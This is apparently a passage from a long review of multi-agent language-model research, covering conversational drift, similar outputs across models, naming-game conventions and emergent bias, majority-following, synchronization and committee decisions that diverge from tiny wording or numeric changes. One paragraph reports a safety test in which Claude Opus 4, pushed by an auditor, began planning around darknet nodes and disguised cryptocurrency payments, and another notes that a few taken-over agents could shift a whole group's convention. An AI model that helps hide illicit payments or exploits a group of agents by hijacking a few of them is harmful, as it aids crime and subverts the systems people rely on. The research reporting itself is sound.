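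Finally, nothing from outside interrupts the pair. In the paraphrasing experiment, interruptions helped only if they changed the structure of the text, and swapping in synonyms did almost nothing. For conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept DeepSeek's usual prompt but replaced the opening "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. None of three conversations then reached the spiritual phases, compared with five out of five with "Hello!". This shows that the starting point matters, but not whether an arithmetic problem at message 40 would reverse the drift once it has begun.

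*models have some pretty funny attractor states* mentions a rival theory that a long conversation between two AIs is so unlike a model's later training that the model falls back on the behaviour of a base model, one trained only to predict text, and repeats itself. The post reports a test on Olmo, an open model whose developers publish copies saved at several stages of training. Some conversations became exact two-message loops of polite, empty phrases somewhere between turn 2 and turn 11. These loops look a lot like the paraphrase cycles. They fit the theory, but ordinary copying could also explain them.

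### Whether a task removes the drift

One objection to these experiments is that people don't usually deploy two agents to talk without a task. Working agents have a job, and they get search results, error messages and instructions from people, which could give a conversation new material and keep it on track.

Giving the models a task seems to make the spiritual ending much less common. Besides the three arithmetic conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran one in which both copies of DeepSeek were tax accountants and one in which both were accountants who help clients evade taxes. Neither reached the spiritual phases. In total, none of the five conversations with a changed role or opening reached those phases, compared with all five conversations without such a change. The difference is clear, but it comes from ten conversations with one model.

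However, a task does not always keep a model out of the spiritual state. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and still reached that state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began with a plan involving darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments and ended with verses about a gateless gate. In these tests, another party kept replying, so they provide little evidence about an agent that spends most of its time reading error messages.

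Other kinds of drift seem to persist more easily when models have a task. In the debates, the models still developed their usual habits even though they had topics and assigned roles. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to move towards neutral positions whichever side they were on, and some GPT agents that had to oppose a statement came to support it. With paraphrasing and translation, the task itself made the cycle possible.

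Whether a conversation between models drifts depends on whether the task keeps bringing in new information. Arithmetic has right answers that can show a message is wrong, but models asked to polish a text can keep revising it indefinitely. Tasks that end in a definite decision can also be unstable, since a small change of wording can lead a committee of models to a different verdict. Threads among live agents on Moltbook, however, tend to be shallow, which leaves less room for drift that takes dozens of messages.

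### Similar answers from different models

Developers often mix models from different companies in a group of agents, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works only if the models differ in useful ways, and several experiments suggest they differ less than one might think.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and was 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

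Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are a weak comparison, because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject, a length and a style. Using the same models' answers, they looked only at pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question. But pairs in the original experiment scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the shared question does not explain all of it.

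Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models might be imitating human writing accurately. Researchers need answers from people to find out whether the models' answers are less varied.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made that comparison with 23 open models and 390 prompts in 13 languages. The prompts came from a public collection, and each already had about three answers written by volunteers.

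| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from two different models were more alike than answers from two people in every language but Basque, or 12 of the 13. One weakness is that the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. Davey and colleagues checked that length did not explain the result for a single model asked twice, but did not report the same check for pairs of different models.

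If the figures are right, replacing copies of one model with different models closes about half the gap in variety between a group of copies and a group of people. The mixed group is still less varied than one would expect from the list of companies that made the models.

How much this matters depends on whether the models also share mistakes. When n agents each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as that of

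n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred agents are worth about 3.3 independent ones. The hundred farmers who pooled their seed trials could be almost certain of the right answer only because their trials were independent. Similarity of text is not the same as correlation of errors, so one can't put 0.75 into this formula. A builder would have to measure how often the models get the same things wrong on the actual task.

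Prompts can help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected metaphors, or told models to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Conversation can also reduce a mixed group's initial variety, as it did in most of the debates between different models. Anyone who wants independent opinions from such a group would do better to collect them before the agents read one another's answers.

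## Coordination experiments: how groups settle on a convention nobody chose

Agents that work together often have to agree on something when any choice would do, such as a date format for a shared spreadsheet. If nobody tells them which format to use, they may still settle on one by adjusting to one another. Researchers study this with very simple games, which let them record everything each agent reads.

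### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with language models. Software picks two agents at random from a group, and each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each then learns what the other chose. Before each choice, an agent gets a prompt listing the choices and points from its last five encounters.

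The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a group. It tells the agent to maximise its own points, so the agent's goal is only to match its next partner. Suppose two agents match on Q while two others match on M. Each has earned 100 points and has good reason to keep using the same letter. If they swap partners and do so, each loses 50 points. The whole group can agree only if some agents give up a letter that has worked for them.

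In the experiments, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters reached agreement with all four models tested: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. At first several letters were about equally popular, and then one quickly took over. Groups using three of the models agreed within 15 rounds, where a round is long enough for the average agent to play at least once. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24.

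Some letters won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, which single agents also strongly preferred. Anyone who had tested one agent could have predicted that result, but others were much harder to predict.

### A preference that appears between agents

Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and asked a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory to choose 10,000 times. It chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with choosing at random. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The table shows the results for each model. Its last two columns come from a later test in which some agents always chose the same letter.

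| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M (of 40) | Stubborn agents needed to replace Q with M | Stubborn agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The result for Claude is weak evidence of a group preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. A fair coin would very rarely produce splits as uneven as the three Llama results.

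The preference for M came from how the agents responded to their memories. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. Agents did this nearly equally for both letters, but they favored M after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose latest partner had said M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and whose latest partner had said Q, chose Q only 45% of the time.

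Across the eight most likely memories, the share choosing M at the third encounter was 56%, and about four-fifths of the bias toward M came from the two situations with double mismatches. After that, agents met M more often and had more success with it, so they chose it more. A tester who looked only at first choices would not find the cause, however many times they repeated the test.

Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to cause the tilt. The researchers repeated the test on a version of Llama 3.1 without this training, using two random six-character strings. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63% of the time after one encounter. The tilt also depends on the options. Llama 3 groups always chose X over Y and Alice over Bob, but split 24 to 16 between F and J.

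### Overturning a convention

Once a group agrees, every agent's memory holds five successes with the same word, and the agreement usually lasts. To test how firmly it holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other word.

One committed agent was enough to move a Llama 3 group of 48 from Q to M, but moving it from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups kept M until 16 of the 24 agents, or two-thirds, were committed to Q. Similar experiments with people found a tipping point of about 25% of the group.

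The number needed therefore depends heavily on the model and on which word the group already uses. The figures are approximate because they come from ten runs per setting, and only three for Llama 3. They still matter for security, because someone who took over a few agents might be able to change what all the others do.

### Whether the models already knew the game

A rival explanation is that the models are imitating a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that descriptions of such games appear in that data and that models may reproduce the known outcome. They gave 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted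 that play would converge on one answer.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that the models seemed to misidentify the game. When asked whether they were playing with one partner or a whole population, every model tested answered one partner, every time. Keeping the first word that works is an excellent strategy with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different words, so agents that followed it rigidly would never all agree.

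Agents may well repeat a success and switch after a failure because of their training, and the reply does not rule this out. But a textbook account of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q. It also gives no reason for a group that already agrees on Q to drop it, yet Llama 3.1 groups did. For predicting a group, where the habit comes from matters less than the fact that first choices do not reveal it.

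Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the software made agreement too easy, because after each match it cut an agent's list of words to the one that matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that this step is a standard part of the game. A later experiment without this step is a better response to the objection.

### How the size of the group changes the result

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had groups of many sizes play the naming game. Ariel Flint also led the earlier experiments, under the name Flint Ashery. In the 2026 version, agents remembered only their last five encounters, and groups still agreed in nearly every case.

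Calling a language model for every move in a huge group would cost too much. Because an agent's choice depends only on its memory, the researchers instead measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each possible memory, and simulated agents drew their choices from the resulting table. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. According to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

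The experiment covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words that earlier research had linked to social bias. Groups departed from their members' preferences in three ways:

- **They amplified a preference.** Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose it more consistently than single agents did.
- **They created one.** Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
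- **They reversed one.** Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The standard mathematical version of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. The other two results depend on the model and on how an agent's preference changes with its memory. When the choice was between "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences.

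Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups settled on "African" rather than "White", based on 100,000 runs at each group size. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the chance that two runs with the same group size end with different words.

| Agents in the group | Runs ending on "African" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
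| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | under 1% |

As the group grows, variation between runs almost disappears, while the gap between individual and group behaviour becomes as large as it can be. A single agent has no preference between the two words, but groups of a thousand settle on the same one in virtually every run. Someone who repeated the large experiment might wrongly conclude that each agent had a strong preference.

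An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first word, and the group settles on word A if at least 45% of the agents choose it. The group settles on A 62% of the time if it has 10 agents, 86% of the time if it has 100, and 99.9% of the time if it has 1,000. The agents are equally neutral in all three groups, but in a larger group the share choosing A is more likely to be close to 50%, which is above the 45% threshold.

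The result became certain at a group size of two when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", but only at about 10,000 when QwQ agents chose between "Black" and "White". A test with 20 agents may therefore be a poor guide to a deployment with 2,000, even if the model and the task stay the same.

### An equation for a very large group

To explain why large groups are so consistent, Flint and colleagues used mean-field theory. They let xₖ be the fraction of agents that currently have memory k, such as five matches on "African", and wrote

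dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The double sum adds up all the encounters that produce memory k, and the term −xₖ subtracts the agents that had memory k and then replaced it through a new encounter. Each possible memory has its own equation, and the equations contain no randomness because chance averages out in a very large group.

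The group stops changing when, for each possible memory, as many agents gain it as lose it. In nearly every case, this happened only when all agents remembered the same word and no other. The researchers then checked whether this state was stable for each of the two words, meaning that a group nudged slightly away from it would return.

For most models and word pairs, either only the favoured word was stable or both words were. If only the favoured word was stable, any large group would end up using it. If both were stable, the outcome depended on where the group started. A new group with empty memories would settle on the favoured word, but a group that already agreed on the other word could keep using it. This helps explain why a single committed agent could overturn some conventions in the earlier experiments, while other conventions withstood several such agents.

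Large Llama groups did not always settle on one word. When the choice was between "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so they kept using both. They also failed to settle on "old" or "young".

In the paper's title, "misalignment" means only a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group chooses. Flint and colleagues say that this does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Agents use the words only to earn points in the game, so a group that settles on "gay" has not expressed a view about anyone's sexuality. Real tasks give agents reasons to prefer one answer, and these could easily outweigh a slight bias. In a variant where agents briefly explained their choices, groups still created preferences, which were stronger in larger groups. The researchers have yet to establish whether reversals also occur in this variant.

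Every group also consisted of copies of one model, so all its members had the same bias. These results don't show whether the opposite biases of QwQ and GPT-4o on "her" and "his" would cancel out in a group split evenly between them, or whether one would win. Each agent was also equally likely to meet any other, whereas real agents usually deal with some far more than others, and these uneven networks may let separate conventions survive side by side. Finally, the four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so it is more useful to know how their preferences arise than what those preferences are.

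### When agents can see the whole group

Agents in the naming game see only one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead show each agent everyone else's opinion. Each agent reads a list of its "friends", each with a random name and one of two meaningless opinions, such as k or z, and then states which opinion it wants to support. The agents receive no points and no reason to agree. The simulation starts from an even split and updates one randomly chosen agent at a time.

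For nearly all the models they tested, the probability of supporting the first opinion closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

where m is the first opinion's lead as a fraction of the group, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 agents in a group of 50 support the first opinion and 20 the second, m is 0.2. The next agent supports the first opinion with a probability of 55% if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. When β is below 1, the majority attracts too little support to maintain itself, and the group drifts back towards an even split. When β is above 1, a small majority grows.

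Unanimity requires a higher β. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the opposite opinion with a probability of about exp(−2β), so in a group of N agents, about N × exp(−2β) will do so each time the whole group updates. This number falls below one only when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most models, β also weakened as the group grew, so large groups had two obstacles to agreement. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could reliably reach unanimity with up to about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents could not agree, so the researchers split them by opinion and let each part try again. They repeated this until the groups were small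 enough to agree.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every size, and DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9. GPT-4o's tendency to follow the majority still weakened as the list grew, but not when Itkin added the totals for each opinion to its prompt.

The evidence is mixed on Itkin's conclusion that the older models have trouble identifying a small majority in a long list. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list grew, and De Marzo and colleagues also found no major difference in simple counting tasks. Perhaps the model can count the opinions but does not do so when asked to choose one to support.

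The two papers also define agreement differently. Itkin counts any stable majority as agreement. This only requires β to exceed 1, so DeepSeek groups have no size limit. Under the stricter standard of unanimity, a β of 1.9 is enough for only about 45 agents.

These results are compatible with those of the naming game, where larger groups were more consistent, because the agents' contexts differ. In the naming game, an agent's context contains at most five encounters whether the group has ten members or a million, so its behaviour stays the same as the group grows and only the effect of chance shrinks. When the context lists the whole group, a larger group makes the prompt longer, which may change how the agent responds. De Marzo and colleagues also kept swapping the names of the opinions at random to cancel out any preference for one of them, which removed the effect that Flint and colleagues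 set out to measure.

### How the wording of the situation affects the group

If adding two totals to a prompt can change how GPT-4o follows a majority, the way software describes a group to its members might decide what the group does. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested this with 17 agents moving around a circle, each drifting slowly at its own speed, like hands on a clock face. At every step, each agent reads where the others are relative to itself and chooses to move forwards, stay or move back. The prompt contains no instruction to line up.

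The software described the positions in one of three ways. The first was a six-number summary of broad patterns, such as whether the agents formed one cluster or two. The other two were histograms giving the share of agents in each of 24 segments of the circle. One labelled each segment by its centre and the other by its two ends. Each combination of model, description and step size had six runs of 100 steps, from matching starting positions. The table shows how many runs ended with the agents closely aligned.

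| Model and step size | Summary | Histogram with centres | Histogram with ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, small steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, larger steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, small steps | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, larger steps | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The description that always aligned GPT agents never aligned Claude agents. With the second kind of histogram, GPT agents often formed two clusters on opposite sides of the circle. A developer who switched models or edited the prompt could therefore change the group's behaviour without altering the rules for how agents interact.

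The summary leaves out some detail, so lost information could explain part of the difference. To check, Ezaki and colleagues took 48 situations from the runs and showed GPT each one in all three forms. They measured the change in its choices on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). GPT's choices differed by 0.29 on average between the two histograms, which contain the same shares under different labels, compared with about 0.09 when the researchers repeated the same description. Adding irrelevant text to the six-number summary changed the choices by 0.41.

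These last tests measured single responses, and the researchers have not shown that layout alone can decide whether a whole group aligns. Claude's groups aligned in 2 of 6 runs with one histogram and 5 of 6 with the other, which suggests that it might, but six runs per histogram are too few to be sure.

### Order without messages or memory

Agents can also organise themselves without memory or messages. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, placed 81 agents on a triangular grid and assigned each agent one of three roles. Neighbours conflict if they have the same role, and the team's goal, given in the prompt, is to have no conflicts. Each decision is a fresh request to the model that shows only the agent's own role and those of its six neighbours, so agents still see the results of one another's choices.

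Local optimisation can leave such a group stuck. Suppose an agent has role C, and its neighbours include three in role A, two in role B and one in role C. It conflicts with one neighbour, and switching would make it conflict with two or three. If every agent keeps its role in such situations, the group can never remove its last conflicts, so some agent has to make a switch that increases its own conflicts.

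Wang gave the agents an optional tool that picks a role at random, using weights the agent chooses. In the situation just described, Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool to leave its role in 21 of 96 trials. On average it gave a weight of 74% to staying, 26% to the move with one extra conflict and 0.3% to the worst move. When asked why, it said that the neighbour with the same role was in the same position, so if both stayed, the conflict would remain. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never made such a move.

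This small difference between single agents decided the result for the group. After 40 rounds, the other three models were stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts. Claude reached zero conflicts in round 22, and in round 34 from a second starting arrangement, and then stopped using the tool. From the trials with single agents, Wang had predicted a 94% chance of success within 40 rounds for Claude and at most 8% for the others. Unlike first choices in the naming game, these trials predicted the group result, because they included the situation where groups get stuck.

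In another of Wang's tests, six agents travelled in each direction along a circular track with three lanes, trying to avoid clashes. In five of eight runs, the agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes. The direction of each lane differed between runs, since nothing in the rules favoured one arrangement. All four runs with Claude ended sorted, with or without the random tool. GPT-6.2 Astra's agents sorted themselves in one of two runs with the tool and in neither run without it. Each combination of model, tool and starting position had only one run, so GPT's single success could be luck.

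## Committee experiments: how a small change of wording alters a group decision

Some developers have a committee of agents discuss a question and then vote, hoping the members will correct one another's mistakes. Committee members read one another's full arguments, whereas agents in the naming game saw only one-word choices. Committees are also small, so chance does not average out as it did in the largest groups Flint and colleagues simulated.

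In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether discussion shrinks or enlarges small differences. Each committee of five agents discussed one of 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds. In the health scenario, for example, the committee had to choose between a single public insurer, a public plan alongside private ones, and a system of several regulated insurers.

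In every round, each agent wrote an argument and a line of numbers showing how strongly it favoured each option, such as 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. After the last round, the agents cast private ballots, and a separate agent counted them and announced the majority's choice.

### Twenty descriptions of the same problem

Commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, so comparing two wordings on them would mix the effect of the wording with random noise. Shimao and colleagues therefore first ran the committees on their own hardware, with no random draws and the order of every calculation fixed. When they repeated a discussion without changing anything, all 20 rounds were identical, so if changing the wording changed the discussion, the difference could only come from the wording.

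The committee experiments used 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI, and nine versions that changed only the formatting. The researchers checked by hand that each version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

To compare the discussions, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and calculated the distance between every pair of runs:

D(t) = (2 / (R(R − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖

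R is the number of runs, p̄ᵢ(t) is the committee's average preference in run i at round t, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. If one committee averages 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and another averages 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, they are 0.14 apart. Two committees that are completely certain of different options are 1.41 apart, the maximum. The divergence rate λ is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20, so a positive λ means the runs moved apart.

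The different wordings gave a positive λ in nearly all the scenarios and often changed the final decision. The decision was especially fragile in the scenarios about health, basic income, carbon pricing and social media ranking. In the health scenario, the runs diverged even when the versions differed only in formatting.

A synonym or an extra line break may seem tiny to a person, but it changes the tokens, and the model may respond to it strongly from the first message. Shimao and colleagues therefore also had the agents vote once without any discussion. In these votes, changes of wording affected the decision less often in many scenarios, including health, basic income and carbon pricing, but not in all. The wording already influenced the agents individually, and discussion usually added to its influence.

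### Repeating the same prompt on commercial models

For commercial models, Shimao and colleagues kept the wording the same and ran each committee about 20 times at temperature zero, so the initial differences came from the providers' servers. In some committees, the agents had roles. One was the chair, and the others prioritized welfare, rights, equity or security. The table shows the results for the health scenario. The last column, exp(17λ), is the growth that λ implies over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20.

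| Committee | λ | Growth in the gap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5 times |
| Different models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

At the highest of these rates, a gap of 0.05 in round 3 would grow to 0.25 by round 20. Using different models increased λ, and so did adding roles, but doing both gave a lower λ than using different models alone. More variety among the agents therefore did not always make the outcome less stable.

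The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In the immigration scenario, λ was 0.088 at a temperature of 0.00001 and 0.040 at 0.0001, although both temperatures are practically zero. If the health results are equally noisy, the difference between 0.0541 and 0.0519 is meaningless, and the apparent effect of roles is uncertain. Across all 12 scenarios, adding roles to a committee whose members all used the same model raised λ in six and lowered it in six. The average λ rose from 0.025 to 0.037, partly because of a very large increase in the immigration scenario.

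That scenario also shows how loosely λ is related to the decision. All the committees below used GPT-4.1 mini at temperature zero.

| Immigration committee | λ | Runs that departed from the most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.0045 | 0 of 20 |
| With roles | 0.0838 | 9 of 20 |
| With roles, but no special instructions for the chair | 0.0304 | 0 of 20 |
| With roles, six different wordings | 0.0300 | 2 of 6 |

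The last two committees had almost the same λ, but only one of them ever changed its decision. A gap between average preferences changes the decision only if enough agents switch options.

In discussions with roles, the chair changed its favourite option 2.8 times on average, while every other role averaged less than one change. The chair was instructed to help the committee reach a consensus, so it had more reason than the others to follow the latest arguments. Without those instructions, the committee typically took 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two, but it made the same decision every time. Removing the instructions also reduced λ in the health scenario, though the effect varied between scenarios.

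Adding random draws by raising the temperature to 0.7 barely changed the results for the committee with roles. λ was 0.082, and 8 of 20 runs departed from the most common decision. Tiny differences between server calculations were apparently enough to produce most of the variation.

The six wordings gave a lower λ than the identical prompts. Shimao and colleagues suggest this means that changes of wording disturb the committee less than server noise does. But λ measures only how fast a gap grows, and different wordings may have produced a larger gap early on, leaving less room for growth. The runs with different wordings also contained server noise, so unlike the runs on the researchers' own hardware, they cannot separate the two effects.

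λ was also positive when the immigration committees with roles used larger models. It ranged from 0.051 for GPT-4.1 to 0.106 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 3 in between. None of these is among the leading models of late 2026, which may be more or less stable.

### How a near-tie changes a discussion

Even at temperature zero, a rounding error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and so change a word in the transcript. The margin is the top token's lead over the runner-up.

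Suppose an agent on the health committee has written "The main risk is", and its two highest-scoring next words, "cost" and "delay", are almost tied. If it writes "cost", the next agent might discuss the budget limit, and the third might propose price controls. If it writes "delay", the next agent might discuss waiting lists. Neither word is a mistake, and the first agent might have supported the same option either way, but the word it writes changes which arguments the others have to answer.

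Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested this mechanism in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, using the health scenario and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They replayed a discussion up to a chosen token and confirmed that the replay matched the original exactly. Then they slightly changed the model's internal state, the list of numbers it uses to calculate the scores, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

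The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (about 12%) at tokens with a small margin, and in none of the 2,560 trials at tokens with a large margin. In the small-margin trials, nudges as large as the internal state changed the text 52% of the time, while nudges between 0.1% and 10% of that size changed it about 4% of the time. In a separate test, nudges designed to reduce the margin changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for nudges of the same size that increased it.

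The researchers then let 15 of the changed discussions continue to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, including three in which the final decision changed. Agents can ignore a changed word, or discuss it and still return to the same choice. Because the researchers selected these 15 from discussions that had already changed, the three altered decisions do not show how often a near-tie changes a vote in practice.

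The nudges were also artificial, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai say they do not represent real hardware errors. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence about those errors. The study ran five open models at temperature zero and compared their output when a prompt shared a batch with others against a fixed reference. Before the two texts diverged, batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. For four of the models, at least 94% of these changes were swaps between the two highest-scoring tokens.

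At a rate of 0.5%, the first change would come after about 200 tokens on average, so two runs of a committee of five that start identically would probably differ within the first round or two. Commercial providers may have higher or lower rates, but the committee writes 100 messages over 20 rounds, so even a much lower rate would leave plenty of time for a difference to spread.

### Divergence in a single model's reasoning

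One model working alone can diverge in the same way. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) gave a small reasoning model pairs of prompts with identical wording but slightly different numbers representing them inside the model. Altering these numbers let the researchers control the size of the change.

At first, the model produced the same tokens for both prompts, and only its internal state differed. This difference sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the two texts then diverged quickly because each new token depends on the earlier ones. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

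Ordinary changes in computing can have the same effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched models between two common 16-bit formats for storing numbers. Between 49% and 100% of outputs changed, depending on the model and the task, even though the models always took the highest-scoring token. For one small model, 59 of 100 answers to maths problems changed, and 30 of those changes began at an exact tie for the highest score. More precise arithmetic makes such changes rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one reasoning model's answers diverged on over 90% of maths problems in a 16-bit format and on 2.2% in a 32-bit one.

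However, different text often leads to the same result. Du and colleagues found that switching formats left only 26% of one model's programs unchanged, but for 97.6% of the problems, both versions passed the tests or both failed. The same model was less stable on maths problems, where 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Single agents with tools also vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) had each agent attempt the same set of tasks ten times and found a gap of 2.2 to 6 percentage points between its best and worst success rates. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

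### What other agents add

On a committee, other agents respond to the changed word, whereas a model reasoning alone continues its own line of thought until it gives an answer. A rights advocate and a welfare advocate may draw different conclusions from the same sentence, and the chair may then change sides in response to both. Each reply stays in the transcript, where later agents can repeat it.

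Shimao and colleagues tested the effect of this recycled text by shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments. Reducing the memory depth from 15 to 3 lowered λ in all four scenarios they tried. A depth of 1 also lowered λ in the two scenarios where they tested it. Some divergence remained, so earlier arguments amplify small differences but are not the only source of instability.

Shortening a single model's memory does not always make its output more stable. Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens their model could use. With very short limits, the altered prompt changed the output almost immediately. With medium limits, the texts from the original and altered prompts never diverged, because the model filled its context with identical tokens before the difference could affect its choices. With long limits, the altered prompt stayed in the context and the texts diverged later.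 A shorter memory can keep a small change from altering a discussion if the difference drops out before any agent acts on it. It also makes agents forget good arguments, and the stability tests did not measure whether the resulting decisions were better.

A model can respond differently to another agent's text than to its own, even when both agents are copies of the same model. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2, a very old and small model. In one setup, the first copy sent messages to the second but received none. One category of response made up about 4% of the sender's output and 25% of the receiver's. When the researchers instead gave the receiver more of its own earlier text, the two copies differed by only about 3 percentage points.

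Recorded messages from a third copy worked as well as live ones, so the effect did not depend on a two-way conversation. The result shows that exposure to others can change behaviour, but not that it makes repeated runs diverge. GPT-2 also often failed to produce a usable response when it worked alone, which modern models rarely do.

Comparing a 20-round discussion with a single vote does not fully isolate the effect of other agents either, because the discussion also has each agent write far more text and gives it more chances to change its position. A better test would compare a normal committee with five agents that revise their arguments for 20 rounds without seeing one another's. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that their experiment has no matched comparison with single agents, so it does not show that a committee amplifies the effect of a changed token more than a single agent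 would.

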